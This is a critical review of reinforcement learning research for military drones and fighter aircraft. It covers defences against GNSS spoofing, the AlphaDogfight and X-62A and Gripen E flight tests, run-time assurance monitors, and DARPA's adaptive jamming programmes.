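*Reinforcement Learning for UAV Path Planning Under Complicated Constraints*, which describes the reception-aware planner, gives two conflicting explanations for its main result, a 36 percent gain in mission success. The experiment compared two versions of the planner, both trained on a three-dimensional map of central Indianapolis. One version used the forecast satellite reception in a 3-metre cube around the drone, and the other used a 5-metre cube. The abstract attributes the gain to including reception in training, while the conclusion attributes it to the larger cube. The conclusion's explanation fits the experiment better because both versions took account of reception, so the value of considering reception at all remains unknown.

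The simulation models the drone as a point that moves along three axes without tilting or turning. The researchers compared the two versions only with each other. The obvious test of whether learning helped would have been to compare them with a conventional planner such as A*, which can use a forecast map known before take-off and add a penalty for cells with bad reception.

### A field trial indoors

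Hickling, Hogan and colleagues (2026) at City St George's, University of London, moved a learned navigation policy from simulation to real drones in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*. Two quadrotors, each about a metre across, searched an indoor mock disaster site without satellite navigation. The system won a 2024 NATO-funded competition whose tasks included exploring, mapping and locating objects.

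The team trained the guidance policy in AirSim, a drone simulator, with an algorithm called TD3. The policy takes in observations of the drone's surroundings and outputs velocity commands. TD3 trains two critics, which estimate how good each action is, and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overrate some actions and the policy then learns to choose them.

The reward draws on the artificial potential field, a conventional method that treats the destination as attracting the drone and obstacles as repelling it. The field produces a reference command at each step, and the policy earns reward for staying close to that command. Reaching the goal and colliding are scored separately. Hickling and colleagues found that a standard distance-based reward was not enough under the same training conditions. A second learned network divided the search tasks between the two drones.

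A conventional system located the drones. Each drone carried a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and software that used the measurements to build a map while locating the drone within it. The altitude estimate drifted in narrow corridors, so the team corrected it with a depth camera and the vertical speed from the inertial sensors. The RL policy could then steer much as it would have with satellite navigation.

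The trial shows that a policy trained in simulation can guide real drones through a cluttered building as part of a larger system. The whole system won first place, so the result does not show how much RL contributed. The lack of a satellite signal was fixed, so the team could prepare for it, and nobody was jamming or deceiving the drones. The walls also gave the lidar plenty to measure, which open country would not.

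### A planner that does not learn

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Path Planning for Heterogeneous UAVs in Contested Environments* (Stagg and Peterson, 2025) addresses uncertainty without RL. In the simulation, expendable scout drones survey an area of 22 by 22 kilometres containing 13 radars, and a more valuable drone then crosses it. The planner estimates each radar's position and strength and tracks the uncertainty in those estimates. It accepts a route only if, at every point it checks, there is at least a 90 percent chance that the probability of detection is below 15 percent.

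Stagg and Peterson tested 50 random layouts. The scouts found an acceptable route within 20 minutes of simulated flight in 94 percent of the layouts, compared with 86 percent for scouts that swept back and forth. Teams of 20 scouts found one in every layout. The highest true probability of detection along each of those 50 routes averaged 11.59 percent, and it exceeded the 15 percent limit on three of them.

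That result is close to the intended 90 percent confidence, but the simulated radars followed the same detection model the planner used. The study also assumes that a drone is equally visible from every side and that the scouts always know which radar a signal came from. The 15 percent limit applies to each point, not to the whole flight. A drone that faced ten independent 15 percent chances of detection would have about an 80 percent chance of being detected at least once.

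Even so, the planner's risk limit is an explicit setting, so an operator could lower it from 15 to 5 percent and ask for a new route at once. Changing the risk in a policy like Fu and Yang's would mean changing the reward and training again. Stagg and Peterson also point out that most earlier work on avoiding radar, including a deep RL planner from 2022, assumed full knowledge of the radars. A learned policy does not automatically handle uncertainty better than a planner, because it has to be trained on that uncertainty first.

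None of these studies tests a learned policy and an uncertainty-aware planner on the same map, so they don't directly show which is better. A planner seems the better starting point when the radars are stationary and there is a usable model of detection. RL becomes more attractive when opponents react to the drone, because the possible sequences of moves multiply faster than a planner can search them. RL also helps when the drone must decide quickly, since most of the computing happens before the flight.

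The hostile drones in Fu and Yang's simulation react, but they follow a fixed interception rule that a planner could also simulate. A policy trained against that rule may learn to exploit its particular weaknesses, and its success rate is weak evidence of how it would perform against opponents that behave differently.

### Policies trained against an adversary

False positions are harder for a learned policy to handle than missing ones, because the observations still look normal. Researchers were studying attacks on RL policies long before the current drone work. Pinto and colleagues' *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained a policy together with a second policy that learned to disturb it. Later work classified attacks by whether they alter the policy's observations, actions, model or reward.

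Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, build on a method from 2019 that lets an adversary take over part of each action:

$$a_t = (1-\alpha)\,a_t^{\text{agent}} + \alpha\,a_t^{\text{adversary}}$$

The adversary gains whatever reward the agent loses. With α at 0.1, the adversary contributes 10 percent of each command, and the agent must learn to work despite that interference. The agent's rewards became lower and less consistent as the adversary's control in training increased.

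Panda and Guo, at Cranfield University, apply this to deconfliction, keeping a drone clear of other aircraft on its way to a destination. The policy observes the relative positions of the destination and the nearest obstacle, along with the obstacle's velocity. It calculates both relative positions by subtracting the drone's satellite position, so a false position shifts both by the same amount. Because nothing else in the observations could reveal the error, the setup tests how well a policy tolerates deception.

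### Switching between policies

Panda and Guo trained one ordinary policy and four robust ones, with α between 0.1 and 0.4, and found that none was best at every strength of attack. They therefore used discounted Thompson sampling to choose between them. The software counts each policy's successes and failures, multiplying the old counts by 0.8 at each update so that recent results count for more. It then draws a plausible success rate for each policy at random and uses the policy with the highest draw. A policy with little recent evidence has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still gets an occasional trial.

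The tests used 100 episodes with four moving obstacles, compared with one obstacle in training. Under an attack that altered the policy's observations to do the most harm within a set limit, switching raised the average reward by 50 percent. The number of flights without a conflict was about 5 percent higher than with one robust method and 10 percent higher than with another. For false positions, Panda and Guo chart only the rewards, which were higher with switching than with the alternatives.

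The 50 percent figure for reward has no fixed meaning, because adding a constant to every flight's score would change the percentage without changing any flight. The 5 and 10 percent gains in conflict-free flights are modest but easier to interpret. The rival method with the closest result also varied less in its number of conflicts.

The selector measures success by how little an attack changes a policy's estimates of future reward. Measuring that change requires both the true and the falsified observations, which a simulator can provide, but a deceived drone has only the false ones. Panda and Guo train the selector in advance on attacks of increasing strength, so it can still start a flight with learned preferences. Their claim that it would adapt during an unfamiliar attack depends on measuring the change in flight, which the drone could not do without the true observations.

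They also call the system antifragile, meaning that it improves under attack, and offer a proof. Their theorem, read literally, implies that the expected reward rises at a positive rate forever, which is impossible when each flight's reward is limited. The argument supports the weaker claim that performance can recover after an attack begins, as the selector finds the best policy in its set. It does not show that a drone would fly better under attack than without one.

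### Training in stages against false observations

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, use a similar task but adapt one policy in stages. They begin with the robust policy trained at α = 0.1 and expose it to increasingly strong falsified observations. The central idea is to stop the critic's judgement from shifting too far between stages. They measure that judgement through the temporal-difference error:

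$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. The error is the difference between the estimate before a step and the reward received plus the estimate after it. A large error means the step went much better or worse than the critic predicted.

At each stage, the software collects these errors from the new critic and the previous stage's critic, and adjusts the new critic to bring the two sets closer together. It measures the distance between two sets of equal size by sorting both and averaging the differences between matching entries. For example, the sets (0, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 4) differ by 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1. The whole adaptation took 2.35 hours on a computer with a single graphics processor.

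Panda and colleagues then tested the policy against a kind of deception absent from its training, a constant error in its satellite position. The policy reached the destination within 500 steps in about 99 to 100 percent of flights at every traffic density. The best of the other robust methods did so in 20 to 24 percent, and three of them almost never arrived. The ordinary policy, which had no defence, did better than several policies trained for robustness.

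In a second test, the false position made obstacles seem farther away than they were. Most policies still reached the destination, but the adapted one needed up to 22 percent fewer steps than the best robust alternative. It also showed the smallest difference between apparent and true clearance, which Panda and colleagues interpret as a more accurate internal picture of the danger. A simpler possibility is that the adapted policy stayed farther from obstacles and so encountered less of the false offset, which the simulation applies only near them.

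These are the largest gains in the published work on deceived drones discussed here, but there are reasons for caution. The first test counted a flight as successful if it arrived in time, even if it passed too close to another aircraft. The figures also compare policies under attack with one another, so they do not measure how much each policy's performance dropped from normal.

The size of the deception also matters. Panda and colleagues state the size of a constant error only for two supporting tests, where it is 0.05 units. The flight is about 13 units long, and the reward treats anything within 0.5 units of the destination as close. If the main test used a similar error, a simple controller that flew towards the apparent destination would still end up well within that distance. The failure of the other learned policies would then be better evidence of their fragility than of the attack's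 strength, and a comparison with a conventional controller would be essential.

The printed reward also has a flaw. Inside an obstacle's radius, the collision penalty is the distance to the obstacle's centre divided by that radius, so it is largest at the edge and falls to zero at the centre, the opposite of what a designer would want. This may be a misprint that is not in the software, but another team could not confidently reproduce the experiment from the printed formula.

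Panda and colleagues saved versions of the policy at three strengths of training and kept the middle one. The test that supports this choice used a false position, a deception the policy had not met in training but which was apparently used to select it. Repeating a test flight 100 times shows how one trained policy behaves, but not how often the training would produce an equally good one. Panda and colleagues leave tests with independently trained copies for future work. Both deconfliction studies come from the same university group, and neither includes a flight with a real receiver.

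### Why a defence against one attack can fail against another

Robust training, like domain randomisation, offers no assurance outside the range of disturbances it covers. The training attacks caused random errors, which partly cancel, whereas the constant false position pushes the drone in the same direction each time. If each error moved a drone by the size of the error, a hundred one-metre errors, randomly left or right, would typically leave it about 10 metres off course. A hundred errors of only 20 centimetres, all in the same direction, would leave it 20 metres off.

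A defence can also reduce performance. Policies trained against an adversary tend to fly more cautiously and may take long detours around obstacles that are not where they appear to be. Those detours can make a mission fail by exceeding the 500-step limit. This would explain why an undefended policy beat several defended ones, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

Panda and colleagues give a mathematical condition under which protection should carry over to a new attack. If the attack produces temporal-difference errors similar to those in the final training stage, the loss of average reward stays within a bound. The condition is useful because attacks that look different may disturb the critic in similar ways. But it does not certify a drone against an unknown attack, since nobody can check the condition before seeing what the attack does. A bound on the average also allows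 a few very bad flights.

### Detecting a slow drift

The other defence is to detect the deception, which Panda and Guo address in another 2025 paper, *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing in Reinforcement Learning Based UAV Deconfliction*. Comparing the satellite position with the one implied by the drone's motion exposes a sudden jump, but a false position that drifts gradually may never produce one. Bayesian detection instead estimates the probability that something is wrong and updates it with every measurement.

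A simplified calculation shows the advantage of a Bayesian detector over a fixed alarm. Suppose the two positions normally differ by random errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and deception shifts the average difference by half a metre. An alarm set at 4 metres would then go off on only about one reading in 4,000. A Bayesian detector calculates the ratio of each reading's likelihood with the shift to its likelihood without it, and multiplies the odds of deception by that ratio. If the odds start at 1 to 999, they become even after about 55 readings on average, and reach about 999 to 1 after another 55.

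The calculation assumes that the size of the shift is known in advance and that the reference is accurate. But position estimates from inertial sensors also drift, so a slow enough deception can look like ordinary sensor error. A more sensitive detector would catch it sooner but would also raise more false alarms, which could make a drone discard a good satellite position. After a real alarm, the drone still needs another way to locate itself, such as a camera or lidar, and a working radio link if its operator is to decide what to do next.

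## Learned air-combat agents on the X-62A and the Gripen E

The studies of navigation under interference took place almost entirely in simulation, but learned air-combat agents have flown full-size fighter jets, with a pilot on board who could take over. The American flights grew out of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated tournament that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in 2019 and 2020.

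### Five wins in a simulator

A dogfight is a fight between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. DARPA selected eight teams for a dogfighting competition, and their entries ranged from hand-written rules to fully learned agents. On 20 August 2020 the winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality simulator. DARPA (2020) reported that the agent won five fights in a row. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes Banger as a recent graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

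If the agent and Banger had been equally good, the agent would have won all five fights only about one time in 32, so it was very probably better at this game. But the game differed from real air combat in ways that favoured software.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe the tournament's rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their agent, built at Lockheed Martin, came second and also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. The simulator gave every agent the position, velocity and orientation of both aircraft, and the opponent's remaining health, without sensor error, so no agent had to search for its opponent or work out which way it was turning. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event told Aviation Today (2020) that the Heron agent's aiming was "superhuman". He added that perfect information about both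 aircraft is never available in a real war.

The simulator also replaced the gun with geometry. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its opponent's nose. With d as the distance in feet, the damage per second was:

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

The rate fell from 1 at 500 feet to 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. A fight lasted at most 300 seconds, and an aircraft that dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet lost.

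An untrained agent almost never gets its opponent into such a narrow cone, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for good positions, a technique called reward shaping. They trained three policies with different rewards, one to get behind the opponent and two to shoot, and then froze them. A fourth policy, the selector, chose among them 10 times a second. The agents trained against 30 opponents as well as in self-play. Each of the three lower-level policies took up to a month to reach its best performance, and the selector took up to a week.

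The two shooting policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on, because their reward ignored the angle of approach. It also had no penalty for coming too close to the other aircraft. It did penalize low flying, with a penalty that rose from almost nothing at 1,400 feet to almost its maximum of 4 points per step at 1,200. The selector, however, earned up to 5 points per step for a clean firing position, so between 1,000 and 1,200 feet it could gain more from that position than it lost for flying too low.

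That is tolerable in a simulator, where a crash only loses one fight. The Washington Times (2024), citing a DARPA video, reports that the agent that beat the human pilot had not yet been trained in the rules that keep pilots safe. An agent flying a real jet needed that training and some protection that did not depend on it.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA had set up AlphaDogfight to prepare for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which was to end with flying full-size aircraft. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the US defence company Shield AI bought Heron Systems, which had competed in AlphaDogfight, in 2021 and took part in ACE. ACE used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California uses to test flight software.

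The first campaign ran from 1 to 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights with AI agents, split between ACE and its own programme. The ACE agents practised dogfighting, and AFRL's agents practised fighting beyond visual range. Both flew a real aircraft against simulated opponents, so a mistake about an opponent's position could not cause a collision. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulations. Racing drones also face this gap between simulation and reality.

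In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The Test Pilot School began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes an officer from the school as saying the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

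The Department of Defense counts 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 missions before the dogfights began, and the official statements do not explain the difference. In the Air Force article *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. That averages almost 5,000 lines per flight, so the software changed considerably between the first flight and the last.

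The figure does not measure how often the developers retrained the agents, because a policy's weights are not lines of code and the total may include the software that connected the agents to the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents learned from "billions" of simulations covering different missions and rules of engagement. Two pilots on board switched between agents in flight to compare them.

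According to the department's summary, as reported by DefenseScoop, the team trained and tested the agents on two sets of rules. The safety rules covered staying within the aircraft's limits and avoiding the ground and other aircraft. The second set, which the department calls ethical requirements, covered combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. Software can check engagement zones and lines of fire using geometry. Neither set, as listed, required the agent to judge whether an aircraft was hostile, and in the tests everyone already knew which aircraft was the opponent.

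Safety pilots could disconnect the agent with a switch that worked independently of its software. Kohler says they never had to use it during the dogfights. That is good evidence that the agents flew acceptably in those fights, but his statement does not cover earlier flights or interventions that did not involve the switch.

The outcome of the dogfights is still not public, and Ryan Hefron, the DARPA programme manager, told reporters that it was classified. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in a DARPA comparison of crewed and uncrewed fighters, given the way DARPA had structured the test. DefenseScoop's report of his remarks does not make clear whether he meant flights or simulations. Kendall also said that a human in the loop would lose because even the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act, while AI takes a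 microsecond. The one agent whose details are public, developed by Pope and colleagues, was far slower than that, choosing a new action 50 times a second, or once every 20,000 microseconds. That is still much faster than a person, but without the dogfight results there is no way to tell how much the speed helped in a real jet.

Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and the ACE demonstrations continued that year. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, notes that such flights did not include real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. An agent that receives its opponent's position from an outside source has one of the main advantages that agents had in AlphaDogfight, even in a real aircraft.

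A later campaign partly filled this gap. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, using target information from an infrared sensor on the aircraft. The Air Force also plans to add a modern radar. However, an intercept is simpler than a dogfight, and the report does not specify whether the "artificial intelligence agent" used RL.

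### Centaur on the Gripen E

Fighting beyond visual range depends more on sensors than close-range combat does. The aircraft are typically tens of kilometres apart, and each side has to decide when to approach, when to fire a missile and when to turn away, often with incomplete information about the other. Mistakes may not become apparent until a missile arrives, which makes the problem a natural candidate for RL.

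The German company Helsing developed an air-combat agent called Centaur, and the Swedish manufacturer Saab installed it in a Gripen E, the latest version of its fighter. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the project. Helsing (2025) says it trained Centaur by self-play, in which the agent fights copies of itself. The company claims that 24 hours of training gives Centaur decades of simulated combat experience. That figure measures the amount of practice, not how well the simulator represents an enemy. Self-play also cannot expose an agent to a tactic that neither side ever tries.

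The flights began on 28 May 2025. According to Helsing, once the pilot switched Centaur on, it had full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres, but a safety pilot could take control back at any time. On the third flight, on 3 June, a real Gripen D, an older version of the fighter, played the opponent. Saab (2025) says the team varied the starting distances and speeds, and switched off the data from the command system in some runs. Until that data was switched off, an airborne early-warning aircraft had been supplying both sides with target data and command-and-control support, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

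Switching off that data tests whether the agent can manage on the Gripen's own sensors. The test is useful, and harder than AlphaDogfight, where agents had perfect information, but it differs from electronic attack because the team removed one source of information and left the rest intact. A jammer could also degrade the radar, and a deceptive signal could show the agent a target that does not exist.

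Accounts of the flights differ in how they describe Centaur's role in firing. Helsing says that Centaur "gave fire commands to the pilot", which could suggest that the software controlled the weapons. Saab's Swedish statement says it gave the pilot instructions to fire, and the English version, reproduced in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), says it "cued the pilot to fire". All three describe a message to the pilot. Centaur flew the aircraft and recommended a shot, and the pilot decided whether to take it. According to The War Zone, the weapons were simulated.

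The sources also disagree about how much of the testing was simulated. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) says the first two flights were "via a simulator" and that a pilot carried out Centaur's commands on the third. Both companies contradict this. Saab describes three flights of a Gripen E in which the aircraft handed control to Centaur. The most likely explanation is that the opponents on the first two flights were simulated, since Saab mentions a real Gripen D only on the third. Helsing's release says a second Gripen was in the air as the opponent but does not say on which flight. The companies' statements therefore establish three real flights and at least one real opponent.

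Helsing also claims that Centaur already has "human-level capabilities" for controlling an aircraft in complex missions. Marcus Wandt, a Saab test pilot and executive who flew with Centaur, told reporters that a human was no longer certain to beat an opponent with AI support. Neither company has published how many engagements there were, how many Centaur won, or how human pilots performed in the same scenarios, so outsiders cannot check either claim. The flights do indicate that the companies could install a learned agent in a standard Gripen E, rather than a one-off test aircraft like the X-62A, and fly it within about six months.

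Johan Segertoft, head of Saab's Gripen business, said the pilot was still the commander and that the agent would free the pilot's attention for other things. The published accounts do not address a practical problem with this division of work. A pilot who has been attending to something else has to judge a firing recommendation quickly and, despite having the authority to refuse the shot, may lack the time or information to do so.

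### Run-time assurance, step by step

A safety pilot protects a test aircraft by watching what it does and taking over if necessary. Run-time assurance gives part of that job to software. A simple, verified monitor tracks the aircraft and overrides the main controller when the aircraft nears a safety limit. The monitor does not depend on how the controller works, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

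The F-16 has long had a system of this kind, called automatic ground collision avoidance. It predicts the aircraft's path and, if that path meets the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system takes full control, which is reasonable in an emergency but disruptive for an aircraft that has to fight close to its limits.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual version on the X-62A in September 2024. It works in four steps:

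1. Engineers write each limit as a number that is positive when the aircraft is safe. For an altitude floor, this is the current altitude minus the minimum. For a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross, it is based on the time left before crossing.
2. They choose a backup manoeuvre that should always lead back to safety. On the X-62A this was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, away from the boundary.
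3. In flight, the software repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre now. The smallest safety number along that predicted path is the margin, m. The calculation also checks that the aircraft would complete the turn in time.
4. The software mixes the controller's command with the backup command, and the backup's share grows as the margin shrinks.

The mixing rule is:

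$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{controller}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,m)}$$

Here u is the command sent to the aircraft, λ is the backup's share and β sets how late the system intervenes. Suppose β is 1, the controller commands a roll towards the geofence at 60 degrees per second, and the backup commands a roll away from it at 20 degrees per second. Positive numbers in the table mean a roll towards the geofence.

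| Margin m | Backup's share λ | Resulting roll command (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 56 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | −12 |
| 0 | 1 | −20 |

Far from the fence, the aircraft follows the controller's command almost unchanged. The combined command changes direction when the backup's share passes 75 percent, and at a margin of zero the backup has full control. As long as the prediction in step 3 is accurate, the agent cannot cross the limit for any reward, whereas an agent trained with Pope and colleagues' reward could accept the altitude penalty in exchange for a good shot.

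Singletary and colleagues flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, with a human pilot in place of a learned agent deliberately trying to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it stayed inside the geofence while the pilot rolled hard towards it. The system also handled the geofence, the floor and a 4 g limit on turning forces at the same time. The force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complex than the model assumed.

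The mathematical guarantee applies to that model, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. The flights are evidence that the guarantee holds well enough in practice, at least for the manoeuvres the pilot tried. A learned agent might test the limits in other ways, since it can change its commands many times a second and does not recognise unusual patterns of commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined run-time assurance with a controller trained by RL on a model of the X-62A, but only in simulation. The controller only had to hold level flight, while the monitor had to steer it around another aircraft.

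Run-time assurance can enforce an altitude floor because engineers can write the floor as a formula, predict altitude a few seconds ahead and name a manoeuvre that preserves it. They cannot do any of this to ensure that a tactic is sound. The value of turning towards an opponent depends on the opponent's missiles, fuel and next move, and no backup manoeuvre is safe against every reply. The X-62A's turn away from the fence would keep the aircraft inside its permitted area but might expose its tail to an enemy. A monitor could therefore approve every command while the agent lost a fight through bad judgement or attacked the wrong aircraft.

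The monitor also depends on accurate inputs. If a false satellite position placed the aircraft two kilometres from its true location, the software would enforce the geofence two kilometres from where it should be.

### Why retraining reopens the test question

When engineers change one function in a conventional program, they can often identify the parts that depend on it and focus their tests there. Retraining a neural network can change many weights at once, and each weight may affect the response to many situations. An agent that has learned a better reply to one opponent may have become worse against another, and engineers can't find where that has happened by inspecting the new weights.

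For AlphaDogfight, Pope and colleagues produced a series of agents and played each 100 times against three test opponents. They entered version 9b in the final because it had the best overall difference between wins and losses. The series also included later versions, 11a and 11b, so more development had not reliably produced a better agent. The performance of their lower-level policies also varied with the opponent and the starting positions, so a high average could hide a serious weakness.

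An agent's behaviour can change without retraining if it runs on different hardware, so new hardware can also require a new test. When Pope and colleagues ran identical networks with identical inputs on a different type of graphics processor, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. The agent acted 50 times a second, so these differences accumulated, and some fights changed from wins to losses or the reverse. The team suspected differences in how the processors round numbers. They trained all the policies with inputs cut to six decimal places and commands cut to two, which kept the agent's performance consistent across processors.

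Flight tests alone cannot supply enough evidence for each version of an agent. If an agent completed 21 flights without a failure, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 13 percent of flights. Even that result requires the software to stay the same throughout, and the X-62A's software changed during testing. Combining flights by different versions assumes that they share the same faults, but retraining may change those faults.

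Developers therefore do most of the retesting in simulation. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes a series of tests that its X-62A agents had to pass before they flew. Developers can compare versions by testing them against a fixed set of simulated opponents, but if they choose versions by those scores, they will gradually favour agents that suit those opponents, so they also need opponents that are not used in training or selection.

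Run-time assurance reduces the problem because the monitor stays the same when the agent changes, so earlier tests of it remain useful. Those tests can still miss behavior that arises from the monitor and a new agent acting together. In Singletary and colleagues' flights, the aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limit as the pilot and the backup pushed against each other. An agent that flies differently could produce an oscillation that no earlier test had shown.

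Companies present quick updates as an advantage. Antoine Bordes, who leads AI at Helsing, told The War Zone that the ability to update the model was a key success of Centaur, and Saab said the team would keep training the agent after the first flights. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin tested a missile-evasion agent on the X-62A, and that its engineers corrected the code and had it back in the aircraft within hours. Lockheed claims that more than 100 test points showed robust transfer from simulation to flight. The Aviationist could not establish whether the company had retrained the agent between flights. If it did, the test points are spread across several versions of the agent, and each version has less evidence behind it than the total suggests. The US directive on autonomy in weapons covers legal approval of changed software.

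### From crewed jets to uncrewed combat aircraft

Quick updates to an agent are easier to accept when a pilot in the cockpit can disconnect it. The US Air Force wants to use the lessons from ACE in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Kendall said ACE's successes contributed to his decision to proceed with them, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the Air Force planned more than 1,000, with the first in operation by 2028. Because these jets have no pilot on board, a person can intervene only over a radio link, which an opponent may jam.

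DARPA's follow-on programme, AI Reinforcements (AIR), addresses some of what ACE left out. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, AIR plans to study several agents fighting together while they see only part of the situation. The plans also include concept drift, in which conditions gradually move away from those in the training data, as they would if an enemy changed its tactics or radar signals during a war. The paper gives no results. A parallel Air Force programme, VENOM, is converting ordinary F-16s so that autonomy software can fly them, which would provide more test aircraft than the single X-62A.

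Two Collaborative Combat Aircraft have flown with autonomy software, according to company announcements from February 2026 cited in *Navigating Without GPS*, a paper from Harvard University's Belfer Center. The paper names the US defence company RTX as the software supplier for General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI for Anduril's YFQ-44A.

How much of this software is learned is not public. Shield AI, which owns the company that won AlphaDogfight, says its X-62A agents used reinforcement learning "where appropriate". Much of their software could therefore have been conventional, and the X-62A is a different aircraft from the YFQ-44A. An uncrewed wingman also has to keep formation, follow a route and return when it loses its link, and engineers can write rules for much of that. The Belfer Center paper does not discuss learning methods. The software's descent from AlphaDogfight does not show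 that a learned dogfighting policy now flies the YFQ-44A.

The Belfer Center objects that the contracts specify what the autonomy software should do but not how the aircraft should navigate without GPS or behave when navigation fails. This matters for a learned agent because false positions badly affected several of the policies in the deconfliction studies.

The paper's evidence for this complaint is weaker than its argument. It cites a congressional briefing, company announcements and general technical standards, but not these contracts themselves. It makes a fair case that the public documents show no common requirement for navigation without GPS, but it cannot rule out that one of the companies has a suitable system or that the Air Force has set a requirement it does not publish.

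As a remedy, the paper proposes a cascade of conventional methods. The aircraft would first compare camera images with stored pictures of the ground, then terrain height with a map, then use local variations in the Earth's magnetic field, and finally rely on inertial sensors alone. In one simulated 25-kilometre flight under complete cloud cover, the cameras were useless, but terrain and magnetic readings gave a position at 41 of 44 checkpoints. The simulation used accuracy figures that were design targets, not hardware measurements, and it left out spoofing.

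## BLADE and ARC: the first programmes for jamming that learns

Navigation without GPS is a defence against jamming. DARPA has also paid for research on attack, in which software has to work out for itself how to jam an unfamiliar radio or radar. In 2010 it announced Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), aimed at radio communications, and in 2012 it announced Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), aimed at radar.

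Both programmes began because specialists cannot update the threat library as fast as modern radios and radars can change their signals through software. Defense One's *DARPA's 'smart jammer' to throw enemy off balance* (2011) explains that someone had to record each new signal in the field and take it back to a laboratory. Yiftach Eisenberg, who managed both programmes at the start, told Defense News that equipment could no longer rely on a prepared "playbook" and had to respond as quickly as the threats changed.

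### The loop

DARPA's *BLADE*, the agency's summary of the programme, and DARPA's equivalent for ARC describe much the same process. Together with the original solicitations, they give a loop of five steps:

1. **Detect.** The receiver separates an unknown signal from the friendly, hostile and neutral signals around it.
2. **Characterise.** Software measures the signal and infers what the emitter is doing and what threat it poses.
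3. **Respond.** The system selects or constructs a countermeasure and transmits it.
4. **Assess.** It watches the emitter for changes that suggest the countermeasure worked.
5. **Update.** It stores the result and either continues or tries something else.

This loop fits reinforcement learning well, with the characterised signal as the observation, the countermeasure as the action and the assessment as the source of the reward. But it does not require RL, because a program that tried each response in turn and kept the best one would also complete all five steps.

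ARC's targets include unknown radars and adaptive radars, which are easy to confuse. John Tranquilli, a technical director at the defence company BAE Systems, distinguishes them in Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* (2017). An unknown radar is missing from the library or behaves outside its recorded limits, while an adaptive radar senses its surroundings and redesigns its own transmissions as it works. An unknown radar may stay the same for long enough to learn about, but an adaptive one can change because of the jamming, so a response that worked a moment ago may stop working.

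### What "cognitive" covers

In the lecture *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026), who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, places RL in the part of the loop that chooses a response, alongside replanning, which revises actions as conditions change. Most of the other work is recognition or modelling.

| Step | Typical methods | Possible role of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and characterise | Classification, clustering, anomaly detection | Small |
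| Respond | Expert rules, optimisation, replanning, RL | Learning which response earns the most reward |
| Assess | Comparing expected with observed effects | None, but this step supplies the reward |
| Update | Retraining part of a model, adding to a library | Changing the policy |

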